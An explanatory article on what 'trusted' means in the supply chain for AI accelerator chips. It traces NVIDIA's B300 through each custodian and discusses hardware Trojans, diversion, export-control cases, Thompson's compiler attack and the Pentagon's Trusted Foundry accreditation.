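# What "trusted" means in the supply chain for advanced computing chips

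## Who handles an AI chip between design and use?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor that does the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence systems need. No company makes one alone. One firm designs the circuit using software and ready-made parts from other firms, a factory prints it on silicon, and other companies package the silicon, build it into servers, sell the servers and run them. A custodian is any company that holds or can change the design, the chip or the finished machine at some stage.

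Buyers and governments often speak of "trusted" custodians, meaning at least companies they rely on and whose failure would harm them. A buyer fears that someone altered the hardware before it arrived, while a government may fear that the hardware, or its computing power, will reach someone it wants to exclude. For both concerns, it matters who had the chip, what they could do to it, and how much of that the next company in line could see.

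NVIDIA's B300, part of the company's Blackwell generation, is a useful chip to follow through the supply chain. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip now used for much of the world's AI work. NVIDIA is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that the company uses outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing.

### From circuit design to photomask

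Chip designers license ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores or memory controllers, from other companies. They also use other companies' electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the EDA market. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), every advanced chip depends on their tools. A block's vendor could hide a function inside it, and a toolmaker could in principle ship software that changes the layouts it generates. The designer can run a block and compare its outputs with the specification, but vendors often deliver blocks encrypted or as finished layouts, which leaves little of the inside visible.

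NVIDIA combines the blocks with its own circuitry and can change any part of the result. For some rival chips, more than one firm shares this role. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on TPU accelerators, and Marvell and Alchip as outside partners on Amazon's Trainium.

What leaves the designer is a layout, an enormous file of geometric shapes arranged in layers. A mask maker turns it into photomasks. These are quartz plates carrying microscopic images of the circuit, and, as Photronics' *2025 Annual Report* explains, they serve as masters for transferring the pattern to silicon. Someone first has to distort the shapes on purpose. Light blurs at this scale, and engineers apply what Photronics calls optical proximity correction so that the edges land where the designer put them. A mask therefore never matches the designer's drawing line for line, and a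 malicious change would sit among a great many legitimate ones. At the leading edge the foundry usually makes its own masks. Photronics, a large independent maker, expected its 8-nanometre masks to bring in revenue only from 2028, and the B300 uses a finer process than that. (The nanometre figures are labels for manufacturing generations, smaller being newer.)

### From wafer to package

A foundry manufactures chips on silicon wafers to other companies' designs. For Blackwell, the foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It makes some of the wafers near Phoenix, Arizona, on a process it customised for NVIDIA, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, a July 2026 Tom's Hardware article. The foundry has the complete geometry of every layer but not the higher-level description behind it, so it would have to work out what a region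 does before it could tamper with it purposefully by adding or altering transistors. It could also make more wafers than the customer ordered. The finished transistors lie under many layers of metal wiring, and the next company in the chain can learn about them mainly from their electrical behaviour.

The B300 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, that sit beside the processor and feed it data at high speed. A memory maker works to an interface specification and doesn't need the GPU's design, but it controls everything inside its own stack, through which the GPU's working data passes. Others may also handle parts of the stack. A base die at the bottom manages the traffic, and *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026)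 reports that Samsung's foundry business has been taking new orders for such dies. The company that packages the GPU receives a closed stack and can test how it responds.

Packaging joins these pieces. Each Blackwell GPU has two compute dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print, and eight HBM stacks. They sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries dense, short connections between logic and memory. TSMC calls this method CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) package most chips, but TSMC packages Blackwell GPUs itself, and as of July 2026 it did so entirely in Taiwan. A die made in Arizona therefore travels some 7,000 miles across the ocean to be packaged at another TSMC plant.

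The packager handles bare dies, memory, interposers and substrates, some of them from further suppliers. It could swap a part, add an extra one or pass off a die that had failed its tests as good. Whoever receives the sealed package sees its exterior and its electrical behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that fabrication of the logic dies takes place roughly 16 weeks before shipment and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before, so companies other than the designer have the silicon for months.

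After a chip is manufactured, someone loads data into it, including secrets such as cryptographic keys. This step is easy to overlook because it adds no hardware, but *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats it as a separate stage called "provisioning". The company that loads the data could keep a copy, and the chip would look no different to the next custodian.

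### From server to user

An integrator builds packaged chips into boards, servers or racks. Wistron assembles B300-class GPUs into boards at a new plant in Texas, and Foxconn is building another Texas factory for the trays that slide into a rack. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Wistron opening that the complete system has 1.5 million parts, weighs two tons and costs $4 million, according to the company's *Built in Fort Worth*. Only the GPU arrives sealed, and NVIDIA's subcontractors help procure the other components. An integrator could rewire a board, fit a substitute part or load altered firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The buyer gets a working machine and can check which firmware it is running, but the result may come from that same firmware.

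NVIDIA often does not sell to the company that will use the chip. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* lists board makers, distributors and original design manufacturers (firms that build servers for others to sell or run) among its direct customers. For fiscal 2026, NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This figure is an estimate, which suggests that a designer may see little beyond its first sale. A distributor sees the order and the name of the next buyer. It could open the crate, substitute used goods, or send the machines to an address unknown to the companies earlier in the supply chain.

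The operator runs the hardware in a data centre, for itself or for customers. This market is also concentrated: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An operator has physical possession of the hardware for years and can replace its firmware, move it, resell it or rent out its computing power by the hour. Customers usually log in remotely to use a share of a machine they will never visit, and the operator may know little more about them than a company name and a means of payment. When the operator retires the hardware, a recycler or reseller takes custody of it.

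Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm listed much the same companies in a conference talk and warned that none of them can see the whole supply chain, according to a summary by SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association.

### Five ways the chain can fail

Hidden alteration is a deliberate, undisclosed change to the hardware or its firmware. Such a change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware Trojan, and it might leak data or disable the chip on a signal. Rekhi and colleagues say an attacker can insert a Trojan only before the chip is packaged, and they rank the possible culprits on a scale of severity. A conspiracy of the designer, the engineers who combine licensed blocks into the design, and the manufacturer scores 10. The score drops to 8 if only the manufacturer is left out and to 6 if only the designer is. Designers know which inputs almost never occur and can set a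 Trojan to activate only on one of them, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to notice. The scores show only order, and they are based on the analysts' judgement rather than a count of attacks. Even so, they conflict with the common habit of worrying about the foreign factory first. For the B300, they would make NVIDIA, as the designer, the custodian best placed to hide a Trojan.

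Unapproved changes need not be malicious. NVIDIA lists among its business risks that its suppliers, or their suppliers, may alter products in ways it has not tested and accepted.

A counterfeit part is sold as something it is not. It may be a copy, a reject, or a unit from an unauthorised production run. Recycled parts are used chips sold as new. Rekhi and colleagues point out that discarded chips often end up in new hardware, which reduces its quality and performance.

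Design theft harms the designer first, but stolen files also help anyone who wants to make counterfeits or plan a Trojan. SEMI lists mostly mundane routes to theft, such as insiders misusing files, poorly secured vendor networks and loose control over subcontractors' access. A buyer who has only the finished chip can also try to reconstruct parts of the design by probing it.

Diversion is the delivery of controlled hardware to a user or place that its licence or the law does not allow. Unlike other failures a buyer might suffer, diversion can involve a genuine, unaltered chip, and the buyer may have arranged it. The extent of diversion is hard to measure. For instance, the ownership estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* do not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

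Finally, a custodian may stop delivering, or stop repairing and updating what it has delivered. The cause may be an earthquake, a bankruptcy, a government order or a decision to serve another customer first. NVIDIA warns that export controls could harm its business by leaving it unable to meet warranty and service obligations.

Rekhi and colleagues name only three points where a Trojan can enter: the design, the combining of licensed blocks, and manufacturing. The rest of the table, including its entries for toolmakers, mask makers and memory makers, is inference from what each custodian holds and could change.

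| Failure | Custodians who could cause it |
|---|---|
| Hidden alteration | In the circuitry: block and tool suppliers, designer, mask maker, foundry, memory maker. By adding or swapping dies: OSAT. In boards or firmware: integrator, distributor, operator |
| Counterfeit or recycled parts | Foundry (extra units), memory maker and OSAT (rejects), integrator, distributor, operator (resale of used chips) |
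| Theft of the design | Tool and block suppliers, designer's own staff, mask maker, foundry, OSAT; with more effort, anyone who holds a finished chip |
| Diversion | Designer, foundry, memory maker, OSAT, integrator, distributor, operator (including by renting out computing power) |
| Loss of supply or support | Any of them |

### Why a buyer often cannot choose another supplier

A buyer who doubts a supplier of advanced chips may find only one competitor, or none with capacity to spare. According to TrendForce, TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Those shares include older generations of chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's share of advanced generations alone is about 90%. In HBM, SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and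 HBM Market Share* (2026).

Ordinary packaging is spread across more companies, but it is still concentrated. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) gave Taiwan's ASE nearly 45% of the revenue of the ten largest firms, and Zeng (2026) puts the combined share of Taiwanese and Chinese companies above 70%. Ordinary packaging cannot replace CoWoS because conventional methods cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

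There are so few suppliers partly because new plants are expensive. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground in October 2025 on a $7 billion campus in Arizona that should begin production in early 2028. Packaging also gets harder with each generation because AI packages are growing larger and need more layers of fine wiring. Equipment suppliers described the growing difficulty to Domino Theory, which reports that fewer companies can do the work. Engineers also design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, so moving to another foundry means redoing much of the layout, making new masks and testing the result from the beginning. NVIDIA lists the expense and delay of qualifying a replacement as a risk to its business.

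Chip designers also compete for manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Logic dies were easier to obtain because AI firms could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. Logic supply has since tightened, and TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that NVIDIA had reserved wafers, packaging, memory and even specialised glass early. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

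Intel and Samsung are alternatives to TSMC. Both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but these were their own processors, not accelerators for an outside designer. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its chips in 2028.

A buyer who distrusts NVIDIA and switches to AMD's or Google's chips gets a different designer, but the wafers and advanced packaging still come mainly from TSMC, and the memory from the same three firms. No buyer can yet get an accelerator that stays in the United States throughout manufacture. Tom's Hardware expects the first around 2028 or 2029, after the whole Blackwell family has reached the end of its product life.

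## What does it mean to call a company trusted?

Anyone who uses a B300 relies on TSMC. If someone at the foundry altered the wafers, those users would suffer whatever they believed about the company. Security engineers use "trusted" in roughly this sense. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy (the rules the system is supposed to enforce), while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a Chinese diplomat. Unless his superiors had authorised the sale, the employee was "trusted but not trustworthy".

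*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy" to the early years of computer security, when trusted components were "those that can hurt you" and trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. In this sense, "trusted" is closer to a warning than a compliment, and an engineer who uses the word this way wants as few trusted parts as possible.

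In ordinary speech, trust is an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats it as an attitude towards people we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property that they have or lack. *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), guidance for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines trust as a belief that an entity will behave predictably in specified circumstances. It allows that belief to rest on experience or mere comfort when evidence is missing. A buyer can therefore trust a company in the engineer's sense without believing anything about it. Gollmann warns that a technical label may mislead the public because they will usually hear the everyday meaning.

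### Trusted by whom, and for what

The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Most philosophers add that A must rely on B to be both competent at X and willing to do it. Lampson makes the same point about machines in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*. A trusted system has to be trusted for something, and a system that people trust to control a shuttle launch may be no good at keeping secrets. Calling a supplier "trusted" is therefore incomplete without saying who trusts it and what they trust it to do.

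What a company is trusted to do depends on what it can do. *AuthenTree* (2025), a proposal for securing packages that combine dies from several makers, expects a die's vendor to prove that the die is authentic while keeping its design confidential. Integrators, who bear the final responsibility for the system's security, have to keep out malicious, counterfeit and cloned parts. The risks also arise at different stages. A hardware Trojan has to be inserted before packaging, but firmware can be changed later. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), an attacker would most plausibly change firmware during programming, repair or refurbishment, when routine reprogramming can hide an unauthorised change. The same paper notes that contractors and integrators usually have to demonstrate reasonable assurance to government customers.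 An integrator may therefore be responsible for chips whose manufacture it did not observe.

An operator receives a finished machine, and its customers rely on the operator for other things, such as keeping the firmware genuine and stopping one customer from reading another's data. The operator could fail at both even if the hardware were flawless.

What a company is trusted to do depends on who is relying on it. A government that restricts exports relies on the same companies as the buyer does, but for different services. The entries below are based on what each company is in a position to do. No official list presents them in this form.

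| Company | A buyer relies on it to | An exporting government relies on it to |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Make the circuit as designed | Refuse controlled work for excluded customers |
| OSAT | Package the right dies and discard the failures | Report truthfully what it packaged, and ship only where the law allows |
| Integrator | Fit genuine parts and load approved firmware | Find out who will really use the servers |
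| Operator | Keep firmware intact and customers' data separate | Keep the machines where they are and excluded users off them |

### The Pentagon's definition

The best-known official use of "trusted" is by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which runs the US defence department's Trusted Foundry programme. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines the word as confidence in one's ability to secure national security systems, gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that design, make and distribute critical components. This definition concerns the company, so a supplier can meet it without anyone opening a chip. Anderson would call such a supplier "approved", which he distinguishes from "trusted" because approval records somebody's decision and doesn't show whose failure would do damage.

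DMEA expects four things of a trusted source:

- It provides an assured chain of custody for the chips, classified or not.
- It ensures that no reasonable threat of disruption hangs over supply.
- It prevents modification or tampering, whether intentional or accidental.
- It protects the chips from unauthorised attempts to reverse-engineer them, expose their functions or evaluate their vulnerabilities.

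The duty to protect chips from reverse engineering makes it harder to check whether a trusted supplier has met the duty to prevent tampering. Looking for a hidden change in a chip is itself a kind of reverse engineering, so an outsider would need permission to do it. The four duties barely address diversion. A chain of custody may record where a chip went, but none of the duties determines who may have it.

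The programme also covers less than its name suggests. DMEA assesses companies against set criteria and accredits designers, brokers, mask makers, foundries, packagers and test houses, among others, but it lists no category for companies that build servers or run data centres. Department instruction 5200.44 requires an accredited supplier when a chip in an applicable system is custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a specific military use. The requirement therefore does not cover a B300 bought off the shelf.

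Collier (2023), in *Why Supply Chain Trust Is So Crucial to the Microelectronics Industry*, argues for assessing people and processes because testing everything costs too much. He contrasts accredited suppliers with "zero trust", an idea from network security that means assuming an intruder is already inside. Applied to chips, it means assuming that no component is safe and testing each one extensively before use. Collier accepts that testing and tracing matter, but he argues that an accredited supplier spares the government much of this work, and will also take small orders and keep making old parts. His consulting firm supports the DMEA office that manages the government's access to trusted chips, so he has a stake in this conclusion. He also assumes, without showing it, that assessing people and processes would catch or deter the changes that a test would have found, and skipping the tests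 saves money only if that is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him. A buyer who tests every chip now trusts the test laboratory, instead of the foundry, for whatever the tests check.

### How one organisation comes to trust another

In an appendix, NIST sets out four models of how trust between organisations can arise, along with a hybrid that combines them.

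In the validated model, one organisation supplies evidence and the other judges it. For example, the Dresden plant of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry company, holds a certificate from BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security. An approved laboratory evaluated the site under the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging security. The certificate runs until 2 June 2028, covers chip manufacturing at that site only, and applies only together with the full certification report. A chip designer validates the plant by reading the report and deciding whether the plant's controls suit the product. NIST cautions that the evidence may still fall short of what the customer needs. It considers the model best suited to cases where one party has time to examine the evidence or has some control over the other, for example through a contract, though a company that buys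 a few racks of B300s has little control over TSMC.

A designer who only checks that the Dresden certificate is still in date relies on BSI and the laboratory instead. NIST calls this mediated trust, in which a third party that both sides trust vouches for one to the other. In a second version of the model, trust passes down a chain. A cloud company trusts NVIDIA and NVIDIA trusts TSMC, so the cloud company trusts TSMC. NIST includes this version even though it says in the main text of the same document that trust is generally not transitive, since people may trust a friend but not the friend's friend. According to a footnote, the weakness is that the first organisation typically has no insight into the relationship between the second and the third. The cloud company doesn't know what NVIDIA has inspected at TSMC, or what it has agreed to overlook. Most buyers of AI chips are probably in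 this position with most of the custodians in the chain.

Direct historical trust rests on a supplier's track record. Janes reports that a supply agreement the Pentagon signed with GlobalFoundries was the third of its kind, and that each of the previous two had run for ten years. NIST says that years of good experience with a supplier in one activity may make a customer willing to trust it in another. A track record is good evidence about failures that customers notice, such as late deliveries or defective parts, but poor evidence about Trojans, because a Trojan that nobody has triggered doesn't show up in the record.

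Under the mandated model, an authority orders others to trust a company. For military chips, Instruction 5200.44 requires the office buying a custom part to use a supplier accredited by DMEA, whatever the office thinks of that supplier. According to NIST, the authority that issues a mandate explicitly accepts the risk on behalf of everyone bound by it and is accountable for the result.

Real relationships usually combine several grounds for trust. In May 2023, GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that DMEA had accredited its plant in Malta, New York, as a Category 1A Trusted Supplier, able to make chips on processes as fine as 12 nanometres. A military programme that orders a custom chip from Malta relies on the mandate, DMEA's judgement and two decades of dealings with the company.

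NIST ranks none of the trust models above the others, and it describes any decision to trust as a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. If a supplier isn't trustworthy enough, the customer can add controls, accept more risk, or do without some or all of the service. Almost every brand of advanced accelerator uses TSMC's wafers, so a buyer who does without TSMC has to do without advanced accelerators.

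### Altered, or diverted?

GlobalFoundries also shows how a company can satisfy a customer and still break the export rules of the state it ships from. In November 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, fined the company $500,000. Between February 2021 and October 2022, according to BIS (2024), GlobalFoundries had sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company with ties to the foundry SMIC. SJ Semiconductor was on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. GlobalFoundries knew that such shipments needed a licence. But a customer had chosen SJ Semiconductor to package its chips, and because of a data-entry error GlobalFoundries' screening system never checked the name. The company reported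 the shipments itself and cooperated with the investigation, which reduced the penalty considerably.

DMEA accredited the Malta plant seven months after the last of these shipments and a year and a half before the fine. The two findings are compatible because DMEA examined whether one plant could protect sensitive designs and make uncompromised chips, whereas BIS examined where the company's wafers had gone. Nothing in BIS's account suggests that anyone had tampered with the wafers. In Hardin's terms, both A (who is trusting) and X (what the company is trusted to do) were different. The failure was also one of competence, since the company was apparently willing to obey the rule and had a system for doing so. Better data entry would therefore have stopped these shipments, though it would not stop an employee from making them deliberately.

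A more serious case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to the company has admitted in court that he helped with a plan to divert servers to China. The servers contained NVIDIA technology, and the plan involved billions of dollars' worth of them. A co-founder of the company denies the charges against him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The offence concerns where the servers went, and a recipient in China could have been satisfied with them.

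Conversely, a distributor that sells only to hospitals in Ohio would not worry an export official, but it could still be passing off used GPUs as new. Sometimes governments and buyers want opposite things from the same machine. Firmware that reports a server's location would reassure a government that fears diversion, but a buyer might regard it as the sort of hidden function that a trusted supplier is supposed to keep out.

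### What a check rests on

Evidence can show that a trusted company is trustworthy only if the methods used to gather it are sound. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why that soundness is difficult to establish. In this Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

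The attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and, while translating it, adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon notice this change. But the C compiler that Thompson used was itself written in C, so an existing copy of the compiler translates the source of each new one. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the translation. After compiling this version once and installing it, the attacker deletes both changes from the source. The source is then clean, but every compiler that the installed copy builds from it will still contain both changes, and every login program those compilers translate will contain the hidden password.

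Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He argued that checking source code, however thoroughly, gives no protection if the tool that translates the code is unreliable. He could have used any program that handles other programs as his example, or the microcode inside a processor, and he expected such bugs to be harder to find at lower levels.

A chip designer is in much the same position. Its engineers can read their own description of the circuit, but they depend on EDA software for the layout and on more software to check it. The machines that test the finished chip also contain chips. Bunnie Studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay by an engineer who has built an open-source laptop and edited chip masks, adds a difficulty specific to hardware. Immediately before running a program, software users can compute its hash, a short fingerprint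 that changes if any character in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of a copy that experts have reviewed. No such fingerprint exists for a chip. A thorough inspection means stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it, or imaging it with a microscope the size of a building. Couriers and warehouse workers could still swap the part between inspection and use. And since hardware computes the hashes, a malicious chip could forge them.

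The lecture shows that clean source code doesn't prove a program is clean, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is corrupt or that all checks are equally weak. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a way to detect Thompson's attack. In the simplest case, the investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the source accurately represents the suspect compiler. Wheeler proved the method formally and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose. The second compiler can contain hidden malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. To avoid detection, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers,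 and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

A match shows only that reviewers can rely on reading the source, and they may still miss something when they read it. The method also doesn't remove the need to trust something. Evron (2009), replying to Wheeler on a security mailing list, said that the chain of trust could go on forever, and that at some point people take something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can reasonably be taken to include many of the surrounding components, which extends the check but doesn't end the chain. His better argument is that everyone has to trust others anyway, and that the main problem with Thompson's attack was the lack of any practical way to verify independently.

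Independent verification is harder for chips. Wheeler names a legal obstacle, that vendors of licensed circuit blocks typically forbid designers and manufacturers to learn what is inside them, and a technical one, that nobody has a simple test of whether two pieces of hardware are equal. The checks may also not be independent. Because there are so few EDA vendors, a second tool may well come from the firm that made the first. Attackers at different stages may also work together, as Rekhi and colleagues assume, and a second check by a colluding party adds no assurance.

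### Is the word worth keeping?

In *Trusted Chips*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Andreas Schumacher thinks that policymakers should stop trying to define a trusted chip. In the semiconductor industry, the term used to have two narrow meanings: a small processor dedicated to security functions, and a product of the Pentagon's supplier programme. Politicians have since attached it to export control, the risk of losing supply, trade policy, cybersecurity and the integrity of critical systems. Schumacher argues that these aims differ too much to share a label. They apply to different chips, different people pay for them, and they have different standards of success. A trade measure might count as a success if it worked 80% of the time and an export agency might be content with 95% compliance, but a weapons system could need more than either. He wants governments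 to agree on specific objectives and improve their existing tools. Gollmann took a similar view of "trust" in computer security, regarding the word as a placeholder that more precise terms should eventually replace.

This argument is persuasive against slogans such as the European Chips Act's call for "trusted, secure and green chips", which leaves open who is relying on whom, and for what. But specifying those details removes much of the confusion without giving up the word. For example, evidence can support or undermine the claim that the Pentagon relies on the Malta plant to make its chips unaltered, and that claim doesn't imply that the company screens its exports well.

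Schumacher also treats the aims as more separate than they are in the supply chain. He describes export control as an outbound problem, a matter of what adversaries obtain, and says that trusted supply chains are not among the proposed ways of improving compliance, although earlier in the paper he mentions a suggestion that trusted chips could help verify compliance. The central question in the GlobalFoundries case was whether a foundry's records correctly identified the company that would package its wafers, and a buyer worried about tampering would want the same information. US export rules now depend partly on lists of approved designers and packagers, and a packager that lied about its work could deceive both the buyer and the government.

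His argument from cost and feasibility is weaker for AI accelerators than for chips in general. He estimates that only 20 to 30% of the semiconductor market, by type of chip, could support on-chip security features, because sensors and power components lack the necessary computing and memory. Accelerators have plenty of both, and they go into systems that cost millions of dollars. His objection that the aims conflict still applies, because secrecy protects a design but hinders outside inspection. No definition of "trusted" can settle how much of one a government should give up for the other.

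## What must a chip maker do to be accredited as trusted?

To join the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme, a company has to open its sites, staff and procedures to the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). The programme puts secrecy ahead of outside inspection where the two conflict, so officials examine the suppliers instead of letting outsiders study the chips.

### Which chips need an accredited supplier

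The requirement comes from Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It applies only to chips used in "applicable" systems that are custom-designed and custom-made, or tailored for a specific military use. Most such chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one job in one kind of equipment. Applicable systems include national security systems, any department system whose failure or exposure would have a high impact, and others that officials consider critical to military or intelligence missions.

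A programme must therefore use an accredited supplier if it commissions its own signal-processing chip for a radar, but not if it buys a standard processor for the same radar. For standard parts, the instruction relies on general risk management, such as testing and intelligence reports on the supplier. It doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that people who handle a custom radar chip can tell who it is for, whereas someone tampering with standard processors at the factory could not easily tell which ones would reach the military.

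If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency that needs the chip can approve another supplier after considering the risks. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) points out a practical weakness in the rule, which is that it binds the defence department but not its contractors. The office in charge of a weapon has to write the requirement into its contract, and the contractor has to pass it on to subcontractors. If the office forgets, a contractor can buy the chip elsewhere without breaking its contract.

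### From application to renewal

A company seeks accreditation for particular services at a particular site. DMEA accredits suppliers for the main stages from design to testing. It also accredits aggregators, which combine several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost, and post-processors, which do further work on finished wafers. A buyer can choose a supplier for each step or give the whole order to an accredited broker.

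The site and its staff need security clearances, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants at DMEA's request. A site clearance involves a review of ownership. Under federal industrial-security rules, a company that foreigners own, control or could influence can't hold one until it agrees to measures that limit their influence, such as putting the cleared business in a separate subsidiary run by cleared US citizens.

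The company must also show that it controls its own work. A later version of Chesebrough's talk (2024) lists the other criteria: systems for managing quality and tracking design versions, process controls, a chain-of-custody plan with procedures and records, and internal and external audits. To maintain custody on the factory floor, staff log materials and people and keep the materials in sight.

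Successful applicants receive a certificate. *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), issued to BAE Systems by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), states the department's "confidence" in the company's ability to deliver trusted foundry goods and services. It lists the fields the accreditation covers and gives a renewal date two years after the effective date. Instruction 5200.44 also requires DMEA to review every accreditation each year.

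The criteria that Chesebrough lists make tampering harder and help identify who did it, but they don't include a search of finished chips. A cleared engineer with legitimate access could still make a change that the site's own checks missed, and the site would keep its accreditation until someone found out.

Chesebrough counted 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023, offering 193 accredited services between them. That count is based on codes that the government assigns to suppliers, and a company with several sites can have several codes, so there were fewer than 83 companies. CSIS counted 82 accredited suppliers in early 2024, of which 16 were foundries. DMEA has accredited more sites since, so today's number may be slightly different.

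Accreditation doesn't guarantee orders. A supplier can use its status only to bid for government work, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). There is little of that work. By 2017 the defence department bought less than 1% of the world's semiconductors, according to *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2017), a paper from the defence industry association NDIA. Fortune (2024) reports that companies in the programme often struggle to meet the department's requirements or to earn a return on its orders.

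### What the sale of IBM's plants showed

During the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA) had its own chip plant, run by National Semiconductor. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The following year the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme and signed a ten-year contract with IBM, which became the Pentagon's only provider of secure foundry services. By 2007 the programme had expanded to designers, packagers and test houses, and DMEA had begun accrediting suppliers. The first version of Instruction 5200.44, issued in 2012, made the trusted foundry approach compulsory for ASICs.

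Two years later IBM decided to leave chip manufacturing and sell its plants to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The US committee that reviews foreign investments approved the sale in 2015. Refusing would have left the military dependent on an owner that no longer wanted the business. The Pentagon reassigned IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016) lists the two former IBM plants, in Vermont and at East Fishkill, New York, under GlobalFoundries U.S. 2 LLC.

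The machines were the same before and after the sale, but the ultimate parent was now a company largely owned by a foreign government instead of an American one. The programme could continue under the new owner, as long as that owner accepted limits on its influence, because it assesses people and processes at each site rather than relying on IBM's nationality or reputation. Site-based accreditation has also continued through other changes of ownership. DMEA first accredited a Minnesota plant in 2010 and did so again in 2017 when it became part of a new company, SkyWater, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. GlobalFoundries later sold East Fishkill to onsemi, which gained its own accreditation for the plant, as I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports.

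Accreditation gave the military less protection against an owner's commercial decisions. In 2018 GlobalFoundries announced that it would stop developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. The military lost its trusted source of the most advanced chips, even though nobody had tampered with anything or failed an audit. GlobalFoundries had a duty to keep supply secure for the chips it already made, but that duty did not require it to develop the next generation. Blessing says the decision surprised the Pentagon.

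The finest process available from an accredited foundry is still the 12-nanometre one at GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York. TSMC used a process with the same label to make NVIDIA's V100 accelerator in 2017. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract for chips at 12 nanometres and larger, worth up to $3.13 billion according to the Defense Microelectronics Activity.

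### Accredit the supplier, or measure the risk?

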